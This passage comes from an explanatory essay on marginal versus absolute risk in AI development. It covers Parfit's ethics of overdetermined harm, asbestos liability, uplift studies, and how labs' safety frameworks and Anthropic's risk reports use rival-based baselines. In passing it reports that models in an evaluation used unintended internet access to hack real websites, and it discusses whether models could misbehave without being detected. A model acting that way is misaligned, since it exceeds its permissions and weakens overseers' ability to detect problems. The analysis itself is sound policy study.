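The principle doesn't cover elections, because a candidate who wins by a thousand votes would still have won with one vote fewer. Glover contrasts this with running a heater during a power shortage, which might harm everyone slightly by leaving them without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Bad medical advice from chatbots is like the heater, since each additional user adds a little harm. The superintelligence in the commenter's example is more like the election, because once someone has built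 it, another builder may add no further harm.

Parfit uses both kinds of case. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of a thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. These Harmless Torturers are acting as badly as before. One explanation, which Glover also gives for the bandits, is that a thousand tiny harms add up to a large one.

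That explanation fails in another of Parfit's cases. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, so there are no fractions to add. But together they killed him, because he would have lived if neither had fired. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

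Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the set could include Fred Astaire, who is innocent, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit also described a case in which Y escapes blame. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y should do it, because the man is about to die anyway, and X is the real murderer.

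A careful AI developer may compare itself to Y because others have already created the danger and it can at least do some good. To be in Y's position, it has to show that the danger would remain even if everyone who offers this excuse stopped. If all three developers offer it, each is pointing to a danger that the others create. In the commenter's example, one remaining developer is enough to keep the risk at 72%, so all three would have to stop to remove it.

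### Objections to judging sets of acts

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected to the appeal to sets and preferred to assess the probability that each act would do harm. Parfit (1988) withdrew the principle in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people together do.

He gave two reasons. We often can't tell who belongs to a harmful group until we know whose acts had effects, so judging the group depends on judging single acts first. And if we give each member a share of the total harm, the share is a good guide only when the average effect equals the marginal effect. When they differ, he thought, we should use the marginal effect. (They differ by a factor of ten in the commenter's example.)

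Parfit could still condemn the two gunmen by looking at what each had reason to believe when he fired. If neither knew about the other, each expected his bullet to kill, so both are as guilty as a successful murderer. If they had agreed in advance, each made it more likely that the other would shoot. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, as in a firing squad, Parfit thought the blame depends on their motives. He added that two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a lone murderer would.

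The leading AI companies have no agreement to race, but they influence one another. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, for example, made Google hurry. This makes them different from strangers who happen to fire at the same moment. A company that pushes its rivals to move faster and then uses their progress as an excuse is somewhat like the gunman who encouraged his partner.

The appeal to sets has a further problem with AI, because several groups could each prevent the harm. The developers could do so by stopping, and the few companies that make advanced chips could perhaps do so by refusing to sell them. There is then no single smallest group, a difficulty Parfit admitted in his book. It would be odd to conclude that either group is innocent because the other could have prevented the harm.

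Judging single acts by their expected effects has difficulties too. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses one that the philosopher Julia Nefsky takes from Mark Budolfson. People sometimes know enough about a supply chain, such as how much spare stock it holds, to be confident that one purchase won't change anything. The average effect of a purchase then overstates the likely effect of theirs. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky nevertheless thinks that we have to explain how one person's act can matter to the outcome before we can add other moral considerations, such as the wrong of taking part. That seems right for AI companies, because a developer told only that it is taking part in something terrible still doesn't know whether stopping would help anyone.

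### Asbestos and the but-for test

Courts also face overdetermined harms. In tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, a claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This *but-for test* applies the formula for marginal impact to the past. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal scholars whom Parfit quotes, thought the test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the same harm. They would also ask whether each cause would generally have been sufficient.

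Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. He would still have fallen ill if any single mine had protected him, so a court that applied the but-for test to each mine in turn would hold none of them liable. They report that courts in some jurisdictions would drop the test and hold every mine liable.

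English judges departed from the test for a slightly different reason in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed the claimants to asbestos, and doctors couldn't tell whose dust had caused the cancer, mesothelioma. The House of Lords allowed the claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to a share based on the risk it had created, but within months Parliament made each employer liable for the full damages in mesothelioma cases.

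These rules determine who pays, and they don't imply that one employer's precautions would have saved the worker. They can still protect later workers, because holding every contributor liable gives each a financial reason to be careful, which none would have if the law excused them all. The same approach could work for some AI harms. Williams and colleagues mention sexual images of a person made without consent, to which several companies' models might contribute.

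Suing for damages can't remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposes using criminal law instead, arguing that anyone who builds an AI that could go rogue and kill people is guilty of endangerment. Endangerment consists of creating the danger, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for a death or prove which company caused it. The article rejects "everyone else is doing it" as a defence. The prosecutor would still have to convince a court that a particular model was dangerous enough, and experts disagree widely about that.

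### When a small difference is an excuse

For a consequentialist, a small marginal impact excuses an act only if the harm is small compared with the good it does. The commenter's example does not meet this condition, because an extra 2.88 percentage points of risk to eight billion people means 230 million expected deaths. On the same assumptions, a tenth developer would still add about 2,900 expected deaths, and the added deaths would not fall below one until the fifteenth. When an act has tiny effects on many people, Parfit suggests imagining that they all fall on one person, because our sympathy fails with small fractions and large numbers.

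The developer should also consider how its example affects others. If one of the three leaves and there is a 10% chance that the other two follow, its departure lowers the expected risk by 11.5 percentage points, four times the direct effect. Glover adds that a scientist who takes a job in weapons research can't campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Parfit thinks a consequentialist should stop if they would lose nothing by stopping and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will stop. A company that would give up useful medicines or safety research by stopping needs a higher chance that enough others will stop.

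Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much. Glover cites an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on how we describe the act. Working on chemical weapons sounds damning if we imagine every scientist doing it, but if we imagine only those scientists whom an equally able colleague would replace if they refused, we are back to considering the effect of one scientist. Forbidding this narrower description can lead to terrible advice, such as telling a country to disarm alone when its enemies won't.

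So a consequentialist has to accept the excuse when the difference really is negligible, but that doesn't mean regulators should accept it or industry standards should allow it. People who believed that harmless contributions are permissible would use the idea to excuse terrible behavior. According to Pomona College, this danger leads Glover to consider whether the idea would be better kept secret. When a commenter objected that people at Anthropic believe they are improving the odds of a good future, Krueger replied that he was objecting to marginal risk as an established standard, not to anyone's personal reasons. A consequentialist could agree with that objection.

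Duty-based theories concern what a developer may do to other people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with you and your two closest relatives in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse. If the driver jumped anyway, he couldn't defend himself by saying that the next taxi driver would have done the same. On this view, people have a claim against each person who risks their lives, and one person's violation doesn't excuse another's.

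A duty never to expose anyone to any risk would forbid driving to work, so most theories with a duty against imposing risk allow small risks, or risks that people impose on each other for a shared benefit. Under these theories, the relevant figure is still the risk that the developer itself imposes. In the commenter's example, that is the 29.76% chance that its own system kills everyone, and the 2.88 points are irrelevant.

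The two approaches disagree about the careful developer whose system has only a 50% chance of being misaligned. Its entry lowers the total risk from 86.4% to 76.1%, so a consequentialist approves. But the developer also has a 16.5% chance of killing everyone itself, and a strict duty-based theory forbids imposing that risk, however dangerous the rivals are. Under a more moderate theory, the answer might depend on whether the people at risk could reasonably consent. They are all more likely to survive if the careful developer enters, so they have a reason to agree as long as nobody can stop the other two. If a government could stop all three, they would have a much better reason to refuse.

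## Reading a developer's safety case

A developer that decides to go ahead often publishes its reasons. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants, and AI companies now publish similar arguments under names such as "risk report". These documents often mix claims about absolute risk with claims about marginal risk. To check one, a reader can find the conclusion, identify whether it concerns absolute or marginal risk, find the baseline, and see whether the evidence measures the risk the conclusion is about.

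Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. These are two separate conclusions, and either could be true without the other. The first is about absolute risk and needs an estimate of the total chance of harm. The second compares the model with older ones, which requires running the same tests on both.

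Most arguments fail at the last step. Suppose a developer calls its new model safe because it did no better than its predecessor on a hacking test. The comparison measured a difference of zero, so the new model is safe only if the old one was. The reader then has to look up the safety case for the old model, which may rest on a comparison with the model before it. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat an absolute score as a measure of added danger. If a model answers 60% of a set of hard virology questions, that figure doesn't show how much danger its release would add, because people might have found most of the answers without it.

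### Four baselines

Suppose a developer tests whether beginners can plan some dangerous task, and 36% of them succeed with its new model. These invented figures show how much the result depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 26 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 12% | 24 points |
| The developer's previous model | 30% | 6 points |
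| A competitor's best model | 34% | 2 points |

The top two rows show roughly how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. The bottom two come closer to showing the effect of this release, because people who can't get the new model will use another one. If half of them would stay with the developer's old model and half would switch to the competitor's, 32% would succeed without the release, and its marginal impact is four percentage points.

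A fair comparison also has to include safeguards. The competitor's model may be able to help 34% of beginners, but it may refuse so many requests that only 14% succeed in practice. If the developer released its own model without safeguards, it would raise the success rate by 22 percentage points among beginners who would otherwise have used the competitor's.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used. They want developers to specify the type and be ready to lower the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

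Anthropic's scaling policy specifies the baseline for one threshold, which covers models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if the team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, so Anthropic can't argue that a model falls short of the threshold because last month's model was nearly as helpful. The threshold for known weapons, one row above, requires only that a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. It has no such footnote, so the reader has to guess what the help is measured against.

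Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses yet another baseline, the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the work. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays steady with AI's help but would have slowed without it, however large AI's contribution. Its reason is that steady progress will probably stay steady, and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for a warning sign, but an uncrossed threshold doesn't show that AI is making little difference. The threshold compares progress before and after AI began contributing substantially, so it can remain uncrossed even when AI's marginal impact is to make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

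### Measuring uplift

Percentages like those in the table come from *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In the best ones, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and the model. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' results estimates the model's effect, and no one in the field has a way to get closer to observing a counterfactual.

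*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About 5.2% of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was four people versus five, so chance could easily explain it. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

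The range runs from AI making beginners about a quarter less successful to making them more than twice as successful. It doesn't support a developer who quotes the first result as proof that AI gives no uplift, or a critic who quotes the cell result as proof that it does. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old.

Ratios can also mislead, because their effect depends on the starting rate. If success rises 1.4-fold from 0.1%, four more people in ten thousand succeed. If it rises 1.4-fold from 50%, two thousand more do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi isn't much worried by an uplift of 1.42, a figure Anthropic cites from a study of 2025 models, because AI will speed up nearly all mental work. Thezvi worries about speed-ups of ten times or more, and most of all about people doing things they could not have done without AI. The ratio is undefined in that last case, because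 the success rate without AI is zero.

Much of the current discussion of marginal risk in AI goes back to an argument about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues complained that people blamed these models for dangers that already existed. They proposed that analysts first identify a threat, then work out how large it already is without open models and what defences exist. Analysts should then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and list their assumptions. Existing defences are easy to forget, but a phishing email that a model may have improved still has to get past the same spam filter. When the group applied this framework to published research on misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

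Outside a trial there is no control group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and defines uplift as how much more harm they caused with AI than without it. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it saw only the attack that happened, so it has to estimate how much harm the attacker would have caused without AI. Comparing against no AI also doesn't show how much Claude in particular added. An attacker whom Anthropic had blocked would probably have tried another company's model, so the uplift from Claude may be small even if the uplift from AI is large.

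### How small steps add up

A fixed baseline can show a slow rise in total risk that a moving baseline would hide. If the best models of 2023 left a 2% chance of some catastrophe, and each of ten later releases added one percentage point, the total would reach 12%, but a baseline updated after every release would show an increase of only one point each time.

| Release | Total risk | Increase over the newest earlier model | Increase over 2023 |
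|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 3rd | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 4th | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 10th | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

If no release may add more than one point to the risk from the newest existing model, all ten pass, and the risk ends up six times as high as it began. Alaga and Chen warn of this danger, that every model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The fourth release would fail under a rule that none may add more than three points to the 2023 level.

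The fixed baseline limits the total risk, so it rules out the fourth model even though that model adds no more risk than each of the first three. Its developer could reasonably complain that it is being punished for three points that other companies added, since withholding the model would lower the risk by only one point. The limit works well only if it binds every company. If one company adopts it alone, a rival can make the fourth release instead.

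A company deciding whether to release a model needs the risk measured against a moving baseline, while a regulator tracking total risk needs it measured against a fixed one. Developers could easily publish both.

### When the baseline is a rival

Comparing a model with a competitor's is the most contentious choice, because it can allow a company to drop its safeguards. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2025, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

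Their wording varied widely. Amazon wrote of help beyond existing tools "such as internet search", which might or might not include other models. Microsoft specifically mentioned open-weight models. Meta went furthest and said a model reached its critical threshold only if a given disaster would not occur without "this particular model". This but-for test has the same flaw here as in the asbestos cases. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is essential to the disaster, so neither reaches the threshold.

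(Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and no longer has the clause that Williams and colleagues quoted. Anyone relying on their review should look up the current text of each framework.)

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, was the most careful. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information that supports this.

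To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to establish. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had worked out whether the model needed them. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders can't find all of them by testing the model. OpenAI would also have to decide how large an increase in risk counts as meaningful. If a company is 80% sure of each of the three claims, and the uncertainties are independent, it is only 51% sure that all three are true.

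The mistakes are also likely to be biased. A company that wants to save money or catch up has a reason to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards, and both errors favour lowering its own safeguards.

Whether the total rises depends partly on the kind of risk and, for deliberate misuse, on where the attackers go. Suppose five companies each receive a thousand dangerous requests and block 99% of them, so that fifty get through in total. One company then weakens its safeguards and blocks only half. If no attackers switch companies, 540 requests get through. If the other four respond by blocking only 60%, which is still stricter than the first, 2,100 get through. The other four would then have added 1,560 successful requests while still meeting OpenAI's condition about staying more protective.

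But if every attacker had heard about the weak company and moved there at once, 2,500 requests would have got through whether or not the other four lowered their safeguards. The argument for matching a rival works only to the extent that attackers know which model is weakest and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt both conditions, because an attacker may use the most famous model, and someone used to a chatbot may find it hard to run an open-weight model on their own computer. They add that two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

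The excuse that a rival is already careless is plausible for some misuse, because attackers could use the rival's model instead, but it is weak for nearly every other risk. Accidents and loss of control don't depend on which model attackers choose. A bad chatbot mostly harms its own users, and when developers each have a small, independent chance of losing control, the total risk is nearly the sum of those chances.

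Another problem with using a rival as the baseline is that the developer may have helped make the rival dangerous. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that other companies distil its models and use Claude in their development, and that showing what is possible attracts investment. If a rival copied half of its dangerous capability from the developer's last model, a comparison with that rival leaves out some of the developer's effect. To include it, the developer would have to compare the field after several of its releases with what the field would have looked like without them.

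Still, companies have understandable reasons to want the clause. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and it is hard to justify spending on a precaution that protects nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, but they worry that if every company may match the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them.

### At least as good as what?

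Older industries compare risks too. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. An AI developer might point out that this baseline also moves.

A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the total risk doesn't rise if the new system is at least as safe. The state of the art in signalling also tends to get safer, so a rule that new systems must be at least as safe as existing ones becomes stricter over time. But a new AI model is added to the models already in use, and it is normally more capable than they are. The same rule therefore becomes looser as the models get more dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

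Other rules set an absolute limit. Designers of large airliners must show that any failure that would bring down the aircraft is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as the most that an industrial hazard should normally impose on a member of the public. These limits stay the same whatever competitors do.

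But an absolute limit is useful only if somebody can measure the risk. Aircraft engineers can learn from records of part failures and an enormous number of flights. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, which Williams and colleagues give as one reason companies prefer to measure differences. A limit of one in a billion would be of little use if a developer's honest estimate ran from one in a million to one in ten. A regulator might do better to combine the two approaches, using a fixed baseline for the tests developers can run and an absolute limit for their final judgement.

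### Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good document to practise on because it is unusually detailed. Its section on misalignment rates the risk in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February. Thezvi and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) both report that Anthropic changed the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

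This conclusion concerns absolute risk. Anthropic starts from the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior in its present models, after allowing for its precautions. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the chance that the problem exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that would get past the precautions. The calculation leaves out rivals, so Anthropic can't excuse a danger by pointing to someone else's. Thezvi notes that the conclusion also leaves out honest mistakes and careless work by the models, and that it covers only present models, though these include an unreleased one called Model 2.

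"Low" also has no fixed numerical meaning. Thezvi would call the same risk "medium", and without a definition, neither side can show that the other is wrong.

Some of the evidence is comparative. Anthropic supports its case partly by claiming that its experience with earlier models makes serious hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This inference is sensible because Anthropic trained the models in similar ways, but it supports an absolute conclusion only if the earlier models were sound and the new ones resemble them closely enough. If each model had a 95% chance of resembling the last one closely enough, and each safety case relied on the one before, the chance that the whole chain held after ten models would be about 60%. Anthropic also tests each new model, so its case doesn't depend on the chain alone.

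The safety case's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without detection, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts Anthropic would notice if it weren't. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a review after OpenAI's own troubles. This makes the absence of observed misbehavior weaker evidence that there is none, though it doesn't show that the models are hiding anything.

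Thezvi also points out an arithmetic problem. Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", and that it was choosing "low" out of caution. But in its eighth claim, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" was the lowest overall rating Anthropic could have chosen on its own scale.

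Axios' headline said that Anthropic sees risks rising. Anthropic's rating has risen since February, but partly because the company became less sure of its arguments, which can happen without any model becoming more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they aren't. With a 10% chance that they are unsound, the expected risk is 0.59%. If the incidents raise that chance to 20%, the expected risk is 1.08%, although the models are the same as before. Anthropic is right to raise its estimate in such a case, but the difference between the February and August ratings doesn't measure the marginal risk of the new models.

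### Anthropic's weapons estimate

The weapons section has actual numbers, which thezvi goes through. They concern a well-resourced group that sets out to make a biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. Anthropic puts the chance that any one such group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Its totals run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. Those totals fit a world with about ten such groups:

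*10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.005%, or one in 20,000*

*10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 2%, or one in 50*

The top of this range is four hundred times the bottom, so someone who thought the two ends equally likely should expect a risk of about 1%, almost all of it from the top end. Thezvi thinks even the top is too low. Large states that believed they could succeed would be more likely to try, and the history of accidents suggests that a finished weapon might well escape.

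Even if Anthropic is right that this kind of attack is "unlikely", the expected damage could still be large. The company writes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects this kind of attack to be at least ten times as damaging. A 2% chance per decade is about 0.2% a year, so the expected damage would be at least twice as large as in the Covid-19 example.

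These estimates give the absolute risk of a catastrophe. Measuring what AI adds requires a second estimate, for a world without the models. Thezvi raises a related point, asking whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. Suppose the 10% at the top of the range assumes today's models, and that it would be 6% with only the models of 2023. The total would then fall from 2% to 1.2%, so later models would account for 0.8 percentage points per decade. Anthropic's share of that would depend on what its rivals' models would have provided instead.

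Anthropic's evidence for this section comes from uplift trials, experts' impressions and comparisons with expert performance. Most of this evidence measures a difference, but the final rating of "low" but not negligible describes an absolute level of risk. Anthropic can validly get from the difference to the rating as long as it starts with an estimate of the risk without AI and applies the uplift to it. A reader who doubts the rating should therefore check that estimate as carefully as the trials.

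The rating also assumes that the safeguards are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on some outside contractors' work. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the filters because the system had labelled the traffic as internal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this lapse as the most serious matter in the document. Anthropic worries most that it may have made other mistakes of the same kind.

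The company has since revised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". Someone comparing the two original documents would conclude that the risk had risen between February and August. The corrected rating is the same in both months, so the apparent rise came from an error in the original February rating.

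## Checking the claims made for responsible scaling policies

Anthropic publishes risk reports because its *responsible scaling policy* requires them. Such a policy ties the safeguards a developer will apply to what its models can do. Anthropic wrote the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

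People who defend a developer by pointing to its policy may mean that its models are safe enough, that the developer adds little to a danger others have created, or that the policy makes companies more careful than they would otherwise be. Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company's models carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and it would have used the same safeguards without any policy. The risk may be acceptable, but the policy did not reduce it. Another company's policy might cut its risk from 6% to 3%, which is a large reduction but still leaves the risk far too high.

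| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The developer's risk is acceptable | An estimate of the total risk left after safeguards, and a stated limit to compare it with |
| The developer adds little risk | What rivals' models can do, how well rivals guard them, and what rivals would do if this developer stopped |
| The policy changes what companies do | What the developer and its rivals would have done without the policy |

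Anthropic's policy began with the claim in the top row and has moved towards the one in the middle.

### From a limit to a comparison

For its first two and a half years, the policy was about absolute risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards ready. If they weren't ready, the company was supposed to pause until they were, whatever its rivals were doing.

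Williams and Freund quote the exceptions, which were in the small print. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to press the US government to regulate in such a case.

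The 2023 exception allowed Anthropic to relax its rules to stop someone from causing an imminent catastrophe, so Anthropic needed evidence that relaxing them would make the world safer. Under the 2024 clause, it needed only evidence that relaxing them would make little difference, which is the same reasoning as Hinton's excuse. The 2024 clause was also much easier to trigger, because careless rivals are more common than imminent catastrophes.

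Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the language that implied a unilateral pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as an unconditional promise, but security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as removing a core safety commitment.

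The 2024 clause already excused Anthropic when rivals were careless, but Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters when nobody can tell what competitors are doing. Suppose Anthropic has no clear lead, and there is a 30% chance that rivals are plainly careful, a 30% chance that they are plainly careless and a 40% chance that the evidence is unclear. Anthropic would then have strong safeguards 70% of the time under the old default and 30% under the new one. Unclear evidence is likely to be common, since Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will often lack the information to know which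 situation it is in.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The policy has no such commitment for the case in between, where several companies are close together and some are careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it expects.

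In September 2026 a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic cited its responsible scaling policy in its defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development. That is accurate for those two situations, but a reader who remembered the 2023 policy would think the description covered far more.

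### When Anthropic may point to its rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Cotra (2026) still called it the latest version on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It allows Anthropic to justify going ahead by arguing that its own systems look less risky given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other companies' systems. Anthropic calls this argument a marginal risk analysis.

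If Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on such an argument, it must add to its risk report a comparison of the abilities and safeguards of its present and future models with those of its competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has separately promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is limited.

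The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

These duties are sensible, and the one about advocacy is better than it looks. A company that says it can't usefully stop alone should be trying to get everyone to stop together, and if it hasn't tried, that is a reason to doubt its sincerity.

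The word "unavoidably" is a problem, though, because it assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what Anthropic's competitors would do without it. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 2% risk and its competitors' models 8%. Anthropic looks careful by comparison. But if its progress had raised its competitors' risk from 5% to 8%, its marginal impact would be about five percentage points, two from its own models and three from its competitors'. The policy requires Anthropic to compare itself with its competitors, but not to estimate how they would act in its absence.

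Anthropic also decides whether the duties apply. If it judged the industry's risk to be moderate, it wouldn't have to provide any of the extra material. If it said the marginal argument had played only a minor part, the board and the trustees wouldn't have to vote. The August report didn't really test these rules, because its misalignment estimate left out rivals.

### Would the safeguards have existed anyway?

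Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at length. He argues that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He also thinks that political support for slowing AI is much weaker than he and many others had hoped. He always saw voluntary commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and if the regulation isn't coming, one company's pause achieves much less.

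Anthropic gives two further reasons. One is that some of the safeguards it expected to need for later models may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a RAND study, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The other is that the thresholds turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it admits that this mostly didn't happen.

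Karnofsky credits the old policy with one large success. He says that without the policy, Anthropic would not have achieved its protections against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This is a counterfactual claim, so we can test it like any other.

Some evidence supports him. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and replies, to comply with the ASL-3 standard. It switched them on in May 2025, before it had established that its new model needed them. A company with no rule to follow might easily have waited until it knew.

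On the other side, Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons, so a developer can build them without Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic's example may have influenced these companies, so they aren't a clean comparison. Better evidence would be internal plans from before September 2023, or a record of why the other companies built their filters. Karnofsky is in a good position to know what Anthropic's staff would have done without the policy, but he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

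A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would have built the filters just as soon without the policy, a 30% chance that it would have taken six months longer and a 20% chance that it wouldn't have built them within two years. Over those two years, the policy then bought an average of:

*0.3 × 6 months + 0.2 × 24 months = 6.6 months of protection*

Karnofsky's claim, taken literally, would make it 24 months. The public evidence is compatible with either 24 or 6.6 months, and even the lower figure would be a real achievement.

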